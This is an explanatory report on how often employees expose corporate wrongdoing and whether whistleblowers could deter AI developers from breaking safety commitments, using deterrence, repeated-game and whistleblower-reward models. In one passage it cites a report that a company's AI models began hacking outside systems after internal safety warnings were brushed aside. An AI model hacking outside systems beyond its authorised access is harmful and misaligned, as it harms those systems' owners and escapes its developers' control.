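# How often employees expose corporate wrongdoing, and whether that could deter AI developers from breaking safety commitments

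## Why detection by employees matters for AI safety commitments

AI safety commitments are promises by companies that build advanced AI systems to test those systems, put controls on them, or hold them back when they look dangerous. Most are voluntary, and a company that breaks one usually faces no fine. Outsiders often cannot tell when a company has broken a commitment, because the relevant facts (which tests it ran, how many people work on safety, which models it is training) are held inside the company. Employees can see those facts, so whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing to someone able to act on it inside or outside the organisation, could help make developers keep their commitments. How much they could help depends on how often employees expose wrongdoing, which researchers have studied mostly in older settings such as accounting fraud and price-fixing cartels.

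Safety commitments need some check because developers compete. Suppose two developers agree to spend three months testing each new model before release. If both do, neither falls behind. If one secretly skips the tests, it releases its model three months earlier and takes customers from the one that tested. Each can see that the other might do this, so each has a reason to skip the tests, even though both would prefer that both test. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma and call breaking the agreement defection. This report uses the term "breach" for an act or omission by a developer that violates a commitment. A safety pact is a commitment that several AI developers share, each keeping it partly because the others do.

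A pact between AI developers is fragile because a developer that suspects its rivals of cheating loses much of its reason to comply, whether or not the suspicion is right. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about governments in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. The paper adds that competition pushes even well-meaning actors to neglect risks that fall on others. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" in the AI industry.

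Detection has two uses in a pact. It can deter cheating, because a party considering a breach must weigh the gain against the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of suffering it. How likely and how early detection must be to deter a breach is a question for formal models. Detection can also reassure the other parties, but only if the absence of whistleblowers is evidence of compliance.

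Employees are one of several possible means of detecting violations. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The technical layers still need much more research before they could withstand a determined cheat. Whistleblower programmes are simple and have precedents, and governments could set them up soon. But according to Baker and colleagues, nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

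Staff can also notice breaches that technical monitoring would miss. A power meter can help to show that a data centre ran a large undeclared job, but it cannot show that a safety team got half the budget its company promised. Employees notice that sort of thing early. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the White House signing described below, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside knew of the danger well before the public did, but warning colleagues did not expose it. Most of the difficulty with insider detection is in getting from internal knowledge to exposure.

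### The commitments in play

The oldest relevant commitments date from May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time.) Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no company's duty depended on what the others did.

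The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes a step further. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (later White House statements list SpaceX in xAI's place). The title is misleading, since "super intelligence" is simply the president's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the signatories accepted:

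- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

The Accord had no timetable, but the White House published one on 3 December, as described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The timetable sets no deadline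 for the auditors to finish any work. The Accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The agreement is only partly a safety pact. Six rivals signed one text and agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which lets each see what the others say they are doing. But each company's obligations concern its own models and its own board, and the reported terms do not release one signatory if another cheats. The agreement is best described as a set of parallel promises signed jointly, and it is the closest thing to a shared pact among developers now in force. It also matters for detection by insiders, a point the press coverage missed, because from the new year every signatory should have a group of employees whose job is to know whether the controls work. However, none of the four layers gives those employees a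 channel for taking a concern outside the company.

So far, a real pact has only been proposed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that they want AI companies to agree on those limits together and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. If rivals adopted such limits, each would hold back on condition that the others did, and the temptation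 to cheat would be at its strongest. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because a developer can measure an unreleased model's perplexity in private, and only its own staff are certain to see the result.

Promises by a single company differ from all of these. For instance, Amodei (2026) devotes a section of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards the legislation he proposes. An employee could expose a failure to keep these commitments, but no competitor has agreed to match them.

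### Three types of breach

Commitments of this sort can fail in quite different ways, and employees are not equally well placed to catch each of them.

A one-off violation is over quickly. The standard example is a developer that releases a model without running a test it had promised. The public wouldn't know the test was missing, but the evaluation team and whoever approved the launch would, perhaps a few dozen people in all. A report could stop the violation if it came before release, but three months later the model would already be in use and a report could only lead to punishment.

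A continuing omission has no such moment. A company promises to fund safety work and then fails to do so quarter after quarter, or it forms the internal team that the Accord calls for but gives it neither staff nor access. Baker and colleagues note that leading AI companies have in some cases fallen short of commitments to invest in safety. Many employees will feel the effects of such an omission, and it lasts long enough for one of them to lose patience, but they lack a clear fact to report. A team may be short of computing power because the company broke its promise or because of an ordinary budget dispute, and an employee who has seen only part of the company may not be able to tell which.

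A hidden project is one that is deliberately kept secret, such as a training run that an agreement prohibits. No agreement among developers now bans training runs above a fixed size, so the details have to come from proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, under which states would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor runs above 10^22. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, exceeded the proposed limit, taking about 4 × 10^24 operations. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips working at 40 percent of their peak speed would reach the limit in about a month. The agreement would also restrict research into better training algorithms, which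 can make a model more capable without a larger run, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other checks, to enforce that restriction.

The organisers of a hidden project can choose who takes part, and they will prefer a small, loyal group. They can tell the rest of the company that the chips are being used for something else. Of the three types, this is the one other developers have most reason to fear, and probably the one ordinary employees are least likely to know about.

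### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims about whistleblowers often slide between numbers that measure different things. Take again the model released without its promised test.

The chance that some employee knows about a broken commitment is useful only if it counts employees who had no part in the decision and who recognise that it broke a promise, because the people who skipped a safety test, for example, always know. The chance that an employee who knows will report it depends on fear of dismissal, on money, and on whether anyone seems likely to act. The insider detection probability is the chance that an employee is the first to expose a given act of wrongdoing. It is lower than the chance that an employee reports it, because managers can bury a report and a journalist can expose the wrongdoing first. The share of detections is the fraction of exposed cases credited to one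 kind of detector, so it provides no information about cases that nobody exposed.

Suppose there are 100 breaches. In 90 of them, exactly one uninvolved employee knows, and one in five of those employees reports the breach, which makes 18 reports. Managers suppress ten of these, and two more arrive after a journalist has already published the story, so employees are the first to expose six breaches. Outsiders are the first to expose four, including the two the journalist published, and the other 90 stay hidden. Employees would then have uncovered 60 percent of known breaches, but a developer considering a breach could correctly put the risk of an employee exposing it at 6 percent.

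Compare an industry with strong outside inspectors, where employees also report somewhat more often because somebody is there to listen:

| Out of 100 imaginary breaches | Weak outside checks | Strong outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved employee knows | 90 | 90 |
| That employee reports | 18 | 27 |
| An employee exposes the breach first | 6 | 15 |
| Someone else exposes it first | 4 | 45 |
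| Employees' share of detections | 60% | 25% |
| Insider detection probability | 6% | 15% |
| Detection probability (exposure by anyone) | 10% | 60% |

The employees' share of detections falls by more than half, while the insider detection probability, the chance that employees expose a cheat, more than doubles. This probability equals the employees' share times the overall detection probability, so it can't be calculated from the share alone.

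The overall figure also governs how much comfort silence can give. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is cheating, and then a year passes with no exposure. If 10 percent of breaches come to light within a year, the developer should lower its estimate only to about 28 percent. If 60 percent do, the estimate should fall to about 15 percent. (Both sums assume that nobody raises a false alarm.)

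The example assumed that only one employee knew about each breach, but the actual number varies widely. If each of *n* people who know would report with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* at 2 percent, the chance is about 10 percent for five people and about 64 percent for fifty. Assuming independence probably overstates these chances, because people on the same project have the same managers and stock options, and whatever keeps one of them quiet is likely to keep the others quiet too.

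A detection probability means little without a stated period. The detection lag is the time from the start of wrongdoing to its exposure. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that wrongdoing still hidden comes to light. At a steady hazard of 2 percent a month, the chance of exposure is about 6 percent after three months, 22 percent after a year and 52 percent after three years. A developer might well underfund its safety team for three years, which would carry the 52 percent chance. A prohibited training run that takes a month would have a 2 percent chance of being exposed before it finished.

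Most of the available evidence comes from cases that somebody exposed, which invites selection bias because those cases may differ systematically from the ones missing from the data. For example, records of qui tam suits, in which a private person sues over fraud against the US government and keeps part of the money recovered, contain no fraud that everyone kept quiet about. In the best-known estimate in the field, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales credited employees with detecting 17 percent of exposed US corporate frauds. That figure is a share of detected frauds, and it would equal the probability that an insider detects a fraud only if every fraud came to light.

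## Models of deterrence: how likely and how early detection must be

Whether a 6 percent chance of exposure would stop a developer from cheating depends on how much it would gain by cheating and how much it would lose if exposed. Economists compare the two with a method that goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that offenders weigh gains and losses as everybody else does, and break the law when they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time. Becker meant the argument to cover white-collar offences such as tax evasion, as well as robbery.

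Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, reduce it to a single inequality. Let *g* be what a company gains from a breach, *p* the chance that somebody exposes it, and *F* the penalty that follows. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome, complies when

*g* ≤ *pF*

The penalty therefore has to be at least *g*/*p*. Suppose that skipping a safety test is worth $20 million. If half of all such breaches come to light, a penalty of $40 million is enough. With *p* at 0.33, the penalty has to be three times the gain, or about $60 million, and with *p* at 0.04, 25 times the gain, or $500 million. *F* includes everything the company loses through exposure, such as customers who leave and researchers who resign, so the model also applies to commitments that carry no fines.

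Only the product *pF* matters here, so an enforcer can halve the chance of detection, *p*, and make up for it by doubling the penalty, *F*. Because catching offenders costs far more than fining them, Becker concluded that, if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to let *p* fall close to zero and raise the penalty to match. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture. By the same logic, an AI pact could work with hardly any detection if the penalties were enormous, but in practice they can't be.

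### Why the penalty has a ceiling

A company cannot lose more than it has, so if its assets are worth *w*, then *F* is at most *w*, and *p* must be at least *g*/*w*. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that the offender cannot use the gain to pay the fine. A company usually can, so it can lose up to *w* + *g*, and *p* must be at least *g*/(*w* + *g*). Fines are therefore a weak threat to a young company that depends entirely on one model. A developer that stands to double its assets by cheating needs to face at least a 50 percent chance of exposure, and one that stands to gain ten times its assets needs to face at least a 91 percent chance.

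Proportionality sets a second, usually lower, ceiling on penalties. If the law or a pact limits them to three times the gain, *p* has to be at least one in three, however rich the company is. Such a limit has practical advantages. Polinsky and Shavell discuss marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a greater one. If skipping one test and running a prohibited training run both carried the maximum penalty, a developer that had already decided to skip the test would have little reason not to do the prohibited run too. They also cite work suggesting that very high penalties make juries less willing to convict and offenders more careful to hide what they did. In that case raising *F* lowers *p*, which offsets some of the extra deterrence.

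### Breaches that continue until someone exposes them

A single probability is a poor description of a breach that lasts for years. Take a developer that saves an amount *b* each year by underfunding its safety team, and let *h* be the yearly hazard rate. Over a short time *dt* the developer saves *b* × *dt* and runs a risk *h* × *dt* of losing *F*. Carrying on is unprofitable when

*b* ≤ *hF*

The average wait for exposure is 1/*h* years, so the developer can expect to save *b*/*h* before it pays *F*, which gives the same condition. Discounting the future makes no difference, because it shrinks the savings and the penalty in the same proportion. At a steady hazard of 2 percent a month, the average wait is 50 months, so the penalty has to equal 50 months of savings, or $250 million for a developer saving $5 million a month.

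The rates at which independent sources expose breaches can be added. If journalists and auditors together expose such breaches at a rate of 1 percent a month, and employees expose them at another 1 percent, the total rate is 2 percent a month. So if outsiders provide some of the detection that deterrence requires, employees need to provide only the rest.

The condition assumes that a company can escape the penalty by stopping, but often it can't, because old emails survive and former staff remember. If a past breach is as easy to discover as a current one, and the penalty is the same whether the breach lasted one year or five, a company that has begun to cheat doesn't reduce its expected penalty by stopping. Penalties that grow with the length of the breach partly solve this problem, as do lower penalties for companies that report themselves. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, an offender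 faces a $1,000 fine and a 10 percent chance of detection, so the expected fine is $100. Lowering the fine to $99 for offenders who report themselves gives them a reason to confess and barely weakens deterrence.

### Breaches that need to stay hidden only for a while

For some breaches the timing of exposure decides everything. Suppose a developer wins a prize *G*, such as an unassailable lead, if its breach stays hidden until time *τ*, and no penalty can hurt it after that. Exposure before *τ* costs it the prize and a penalty *F* as well. Let *P* be the chance of exposure before *τ*. The developer expects to win (1 − *P*)*G* and to lose *PF*, so it complies when

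(1 − *P*)*G* ≤ *PF*

This means that *P* must be at least *G*/(*G* + *F*). If the penalty equals the prize, an even chance of timely exposure is enough to deter. In the basic model, where the offender keeps the gain even after exposure, a penalty of that size would deter only if exposure were certain. Losing the prize is a large part of the punishment, but a further penalty is still needed, because a cheat who loses only the prize ends up no worse off than if it had complied.

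The table shows how large the penalty has to be when the hazard is 2 percent a month.

| Months the breach must stay hidden | Chance of exposure in time | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 49 |
| 3 | 6% | 16 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.6 |
| 36 | 52% | 0.9 |

Few companies could pay a penalty of 49 times the value of an unassailable lead, so at this rate of detection no penalty is likely to deter a breach that takes only a month.

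Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a condition of this kind to two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. Either country can secretly resume. Monitors find evidence of cheating at random times but at a steady average rate, and the other country must act within a "response window" before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't discovered in time, and 1.0 if both race. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if it isn't discovered in time and loses 1.5 if it is, so the chance of timely discovery must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, to deter cheating. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, not estimates.

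With a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance of detection corresponds to about 0.032 findings a month. The pact would still deter cheating even though the average wait for a finding would be 31 months, far longer than the window. But deterrence here means only that cheating isn't worth the risk, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To reduce that to 10 percent, monitors would need to find evidence about six times as often.

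The time available to detect cheating also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's calibration, the weaker country needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. The rate of findings needed to deter it doubles over those two years, from 0.032 to 0.067 a month, so a rate that is high enough in the first year may be too low in the second, even if nobody has cheated. After month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the pact is worth to either side. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

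### When the only penalty is the end of the pact

In Gan's model, a party that cheats is punished by its rival's return to racing rather than by a fine. This threat is believable only if the rival would rather race than hold back and fall behind. A pact among companies could work the same way, without a court or regulator to enforce it.

Game theorists analyse such pacts as repeated games in which every developer chooses each period whether to comply. Let *T* be a developer's payoff in a period when it alone cheats, *R* its payoff when everyone complies, and *P*′ its payoff after the pact has collapsed (*P*′ is unrelated to the probability *P*). The discount factor *δ* is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. The others detect cheating with probability *p* in the period it happens, and if they do, they stop cooperating for good.

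Cheating once brings an immediate gain of *T* − *R*. Detection costs the cheat *R* − *P*′ in every later period, and that stream of losses is worth *δ*(*R* − *P*′)/(1 − *δ*) today. The cheat suffers it with probability *p*. Multiplying by *p*, and then multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ*, gives the condition for compliance:

(*T* − *R*)(1 − *δ*) ≤ *δp*(*R* − *P*′)

If cheating for one period is unprofitable, cheating in every period is too, because the cheat faces the same trade-off each time.

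If *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P*′ = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, the left side is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.9 × 2 × *p* = 1.8*p*, so *p* must be at least 1/9, or about 0.11. A one-in-nine chance of detection per period is enough, even without a fine, because the pact is worth so much to its members over the years.

That result depends heavily on how much developers value the future. With *δ* at 0.8 the required *p* rises to 0.25, and with *δ* at 0.5 it reaches 1, so only certain detection would work. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next period in which the pact still matters. If developers think there is a 30 percent chance in each period that somebody wins the race outright, a *δ* of 0.9 becomes 0.63 and the required *p* rises from 0.11 to 0.59. A larger prize also raises the required *p*. Increasing *T* from 5 to 15 raises it to 0.67, and once *T*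 passes 21 even certain detection is not enough. A pact enforced only by the threat of its own collapse is therefore weakest when one more breach might win the race.

### The cost of false alarms

In the models so far, every alarm is true. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which alarms can be false. The members agree to restrict output to keep prices high, but they cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which drops if a member overproduces but also if demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before they resume cooperating.

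In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out. The firms know that weak demand caused the fall in price, yet they have to start a price war, because overproducing would become profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

The same problem raises the detection probability that an AI pact needs. Let *q* be the chance of an alarm in a period when nobody has cheated, and let *p* now be the chance of an alarm when somebody has. Cheating raises the risk of collapse only from *q* to *p*. The pact is also worth less to begin with, because it may collapse however well everyone behaves. The condition becomes

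(*T* − *R*)(1 − *δ* + *δq*) ≤ *δ*(*p* − *q*)(*R* − *P*′)

With the same payoffs and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each period, the required *p* nearly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.21. An honest pact would last 20 periods on average, and its advantage over having no pact would fall by about 31 percent.

Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar result for courts. Suppose that when a company is investigated, the court acquits it with probability *ε*A if it is guilty and convicts it with probability *ε*C if it is innocent. Companies then comply only when *g* ≤ (1 − *ε*A − *ε*C)*pF*. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals do, because a company that may pay the penalty even if it complies has less reason to do so.

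In Green and Porter's model, a cartel limits the damage by punishing for a while and then resuming cooperation. A pact can do the same, but detection must then be more likely. If members suspend cooperation for five periods instead of forever, the required *p* in the example rises from 0.11 to 0.27, even without false alarms.

Indirect signals are more ambiguous than an employee's report. A falling price implicates every member of the cartel equally, and a rival's surprisingly strong model might come from a secret training run or from a good idea. An employee can name the company responsible and produce documents, which the other members can check before they react. Checking takes time, though, and delay weakens the pact. In Gan's example, a two-month delay between discovery and response makes the pact stop working at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

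### How a race changes the payoffs

The analysis above takes the gain from cheating as given, but in a race that gain depends on the size of the prize, the developer's position and how dangerous the developer thinks the technology is.

The best-known model of an AI race is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each developer can cut safety to improve its chance of finishing first, which encourages the others to do the same. The value of finishing first thus becomes part of the payoff from cheating (*G* or *T* in the conditions above), and the detection needed to deter cheating grows with it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they also risk a setback, and that risk rises with the number of precautions they skip. A developer that believes a skipped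 test might have caught an expensive failure therefore has less to gain from skipping it, even if nobody would find out.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory race in which participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave the same way, a detection probability high enough to restrain the leader may not restrain one that is behind.

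*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing towards superintelligence face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will race. The payoff from racing alone (*T*) is then smaller than the payoff from mutual restraint (*R*), so neither side needs deterring, but each needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. The paper argues that verification can be imperfect because the confidence required is always short of certainty, and that it falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with mutual racing.

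The game that developers are playing may change as the technology advances. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out the profits of both. While the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. Deterrence therefore matters more at the earlier stage, while at the later stage it matters more to reassure each firm that the other will stop.

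Speed of detection still matters at the later stage, but there each firm has to detect that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm learns this after a random delay. If the delay tends to be long, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival following in time, and racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. If the delay is short enough, both firms always stop eventually, though each would prefer to stop second. When firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped becomes more attractive than stopping first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also includes a delay familiar in AI, in which a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a deployment lag.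 Employees are among the few people who could reveal those capabilities sooner.

### Certainty against severity

In the basic model, a 10 percent rise in the chance of detection deters exactly as much as a 10 percent rise in the penalty. Judges have long believed that the chance of detection matters more, but Becker pointed out that in his theory this can be true only if offenders enjoy risk. If they dislike risk, the penalty should matter more.

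The evidence supports the judges. Nagin's review of research on crime, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people and that making long sentences longer adds little. Of the five studies of imprisonment that Nagin finds convincing, three detected no deterrent effect from heavier penalties. One of the three found no clear drop in offending in Florida around the age of 18, when young people move from juvenile courts to much harsher adult ones. A study of California's "three strikes" law did find that people with two strikes, who faced at least 25 years for a third, had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than similar people with one. Nagin considers this effect moderate and says the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of the economic literature, likewise found considerable evidence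 that crime responds to policing and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

Even certain detection would deter nobody if it had no consequences. In the remaining study of Nagin's five, a randomised trial, the near-certain prospect of a short spell in jail got many people to pay overdue court fines. Nagin also suggests that being caught might matter more than the sentence because a person can lose friends, reputation and work just by being arrested. Exposure may do similar harm to an AI company whose staff and customers care about safety. The speed of punishment matters a lot in the models above, but criminologists know little about it, partly because it is hard to measure.

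Most of this research concerns street crime, and companies might weigh risks more carefully than street criminals do. There is less evidence on companies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime. Among single strategies (new laws, punishment and regulatory policy), only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and it did not do so consistently. Combinations of strategies had a consistent, significant deterrent effect. These findings don't provide a number to use in place of *pF*, but they are a reason to distrust any scheme that relies on a penalty of 25 times the gain to make up for a 4 percent chance of detection.

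### Who decides, and what they believe

Managers decide whether a company breaches a commitment, and they act on what they believe *p* to be. Van Rooij, in *How to Punish a Corporation*, writes that corporate offenders, like other offenders, do not know how the law is enforced or how certain or severe punishment is. Polinsky and Shavell accept the point and replace the true values with perceived ones. Deterrence can therefore lag behind enforcement. If enforcers raise the chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent and offenders take a year to notice, the extra effort deters hardly anyone in that year. Executives may likewise ignore a new channel for whistleblowers until somebody uses it. Conversely, one famous case might lead managers to overestimate the chance of exposure.

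When a company is fined, its managers may also not bear the penalty. In theory the company can still make them careful through their contracts, but no contract can take more from a manager than the manager owns. Polinsky and Shavell note that the threat of lower pay or dismissal may fail to stop employees from, for example, rigging bids. They see this as a reason to make individuals criminally liable in some cases.

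Slow detection widens the gap between the manager's incentives and the company's. If a breach has a 2 percent chance of coming to light each month, and the manager who ordered it stays for three years on average with a constant monthly chance of leaving, the probability that exposure comes before the manager leaves is about 42 percent, even if exposure is certain eventually. A manager who collects a bonus for an early launch and expects to leave before the scandal can find a breach worthwhile when the company, given the same figures, would not.

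## Models and laboratory experiments on when an insider reports

The deterrence models take the chance of detection as given. When detection relies on employees reporting, that chance depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

Suppose an employee knows about a breach. Let *M* be the value they place on seeing it stopped, *W* the reward for a successful report, and *s* the chance that somebody with the power to act believes them and acts. Let *K* be the expected cost of reporting, which covers both retaliation and lasting damage to their career. The employee reports when

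*s*(*M* + *W*) > *K*

The chance of being believed multiplies only the left side, because an employer can punish an employee whose report led nowhere.

Suppose an engineer will receive $3 million in shares only if they stay at the company, and sees a 40 percent chance of losing them by reporting. *K* is then $1.2 million. If one report in ten leads to action, *M* and *W* together must exceed $12 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects (Givati 2017, *Of Snitches and Riches*), so even at the top rate, a $12 million reward would require a $40 million fine. Breaking most AI safety commitments carries no fine, so there would be no reward and *M* alone would have to exceed $12 million. But if half of all reports led to action, *M* would need to exceed only $2.4 million.

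### Motives

Some employees also value speaking up in itself, whether or not it does any good. For them the condition has an extra term, *D*, which doesn't depend on being believed:

*D* + *s*(*M* + *W*) > *K*

In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) model competing psychological theories of whistleblowing as different rules for deciding whether to report, and work out how a regulator should respond under each. They find that the best policy depends on which theory is right, but generally involves neither the highest possible penalties nor routinely pursuing complaints, even when pursuing them costs nothing.

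Employees' motives affect when they report. An employee who wants a clear conscience will report however the regulator responds, but one who wants to prevent harm will give up if the regulator ignores most tips. An employee with a grudge has more reason to report when the penalty is large, and may report something trivial. Heavy penalties could therefore bring a regulator more bad complaints as well as more good ones.

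Most of the evidence on motives suggests that insiders report for moral reasons. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 87 percent appeared to have moral reasons for reporting and 27 percent had financial ones, though rewards were rarely on offer. Fear of retaliation was a reason not to report in more than 40 percent of cases. The sample contains only people who reported successfully, and colleagues who stayed silent may have had the same moral views. James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz used a survey of more than 42,000 US government employees and found that moral concerns mattered more than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with rewards at work, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*.

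People who have reported wrongdoing may remember their reasons as nobler than they were. A study could avoid this problem by measuring employees' attitudes first and then waiting to see who reports, but Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, know of no such study.

### How large a reward needs to be

According to Givati, the smallest reward that would deter a company from breaking the law depends on how much the company gains relative to the penalty, how much the employee loses by reporting, and how likely a report is to succeed.

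A simple case shows how these fit together. Suppose one employee knows about each breach and cares only about money, and that employees' costs of reporting range evenly from zero to a maximum, *K*max. A fraction *sW*/*K*max of employees will report, and a fraction *s* of their reports will succeed, so the company pays the penalty with probability *s*²*W*/*K*max. To deter the company, this must be at least *g*/*F*, its gain divided by the penalty. The reward therefore has to satisfy

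*W* ≥ (*g*/*F*) × *K*max/*s*²

If the penalty is ten times the gain, costs range up to $2 million and half of reports succeed, the reward must be at least $800,000. If only a quarter succeed, it must be at least $3.2 million. Halving the success rate quadruples the required reward because fewer employees report and more of their reports fail.

Givati concludes that minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones. The law punishes minor violations more lightly, so companies must face a higher chance of a report to be deterred. Givati also concludes that young employees at a start-up may need larger rewards than workers about to retire from a car manufacturer, because they have more of a career to lose. Many AI researchers are in a similar position to the start-up employees.

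False reports weaken deterrence, just as wrongful convictions do. Givati recommends that a government that has already decided to use rewards respond by raising them, arguing that this increases true reports by more than false ones. Givati's earlier *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016) finds that rewards are better than employing investigators when the risk of a false report is small. It also finds that the best reward does not always rise with the risk of false reports or with the personal losses from making a true one.

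A large external reward can also change when employees speak up. Iwasaki (2025) models employees who can warn their own company, which may prevent an offence, or report it to a regulator for a reward. As the reward grows, the probability of an internal report first rises and then falls to zero. Iwasaki explains the fall in *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). An employee who prevents the offence gives up the reward for reporting it, so if the reward is big enough, most will let the offence go ahead. If the offence were skipping a promised safety test, a report after release would come too late.

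### When many people know

One person's silence matters less if other people know too. The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, gives the chance that at least one of *n* people reports if they decide independently and each reports with probability *r*. If *r* is 2 percent, 19 people give the 32 percent chance of detection that Gan's two-country example requires, and 200 people give a 98 percent chance. If the formula were right, no large project could stay secret for long.

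But people in the same company do not decide independently. Suppose 2 percent is an average across projects. In one project out of ten, staff have lost all trust in management and each reports with probability 20 percent, while in the other nine nobody would ever report. With 50 people on every project, the chance that a given project produces a report is 10 percent, compared with 64 percent under the formula. Adding more people to each project barely raises that chance.

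Employees may also hold back because they expect a colleague to report, a situation that game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that each of *n* employees values the end of the breach at *v*, that one report is enough to end it, and that reporting costs *c*, which is less than *v*. An employee who is the only one to know will report. In a group, each employee would rather that somebody else did it. If they all behave alike, they report with a probability that makes each indifferent between reporting and leaving it to the others:

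*v* − *c* = *v*(1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* − 1))

The chance that nobody reports is then (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)), which rises with *n*. If the cost is half the value, the chance of a report falls from 100 percent with one employee to 75 percent with two, 58 percent with five and 51 percent with fifty.

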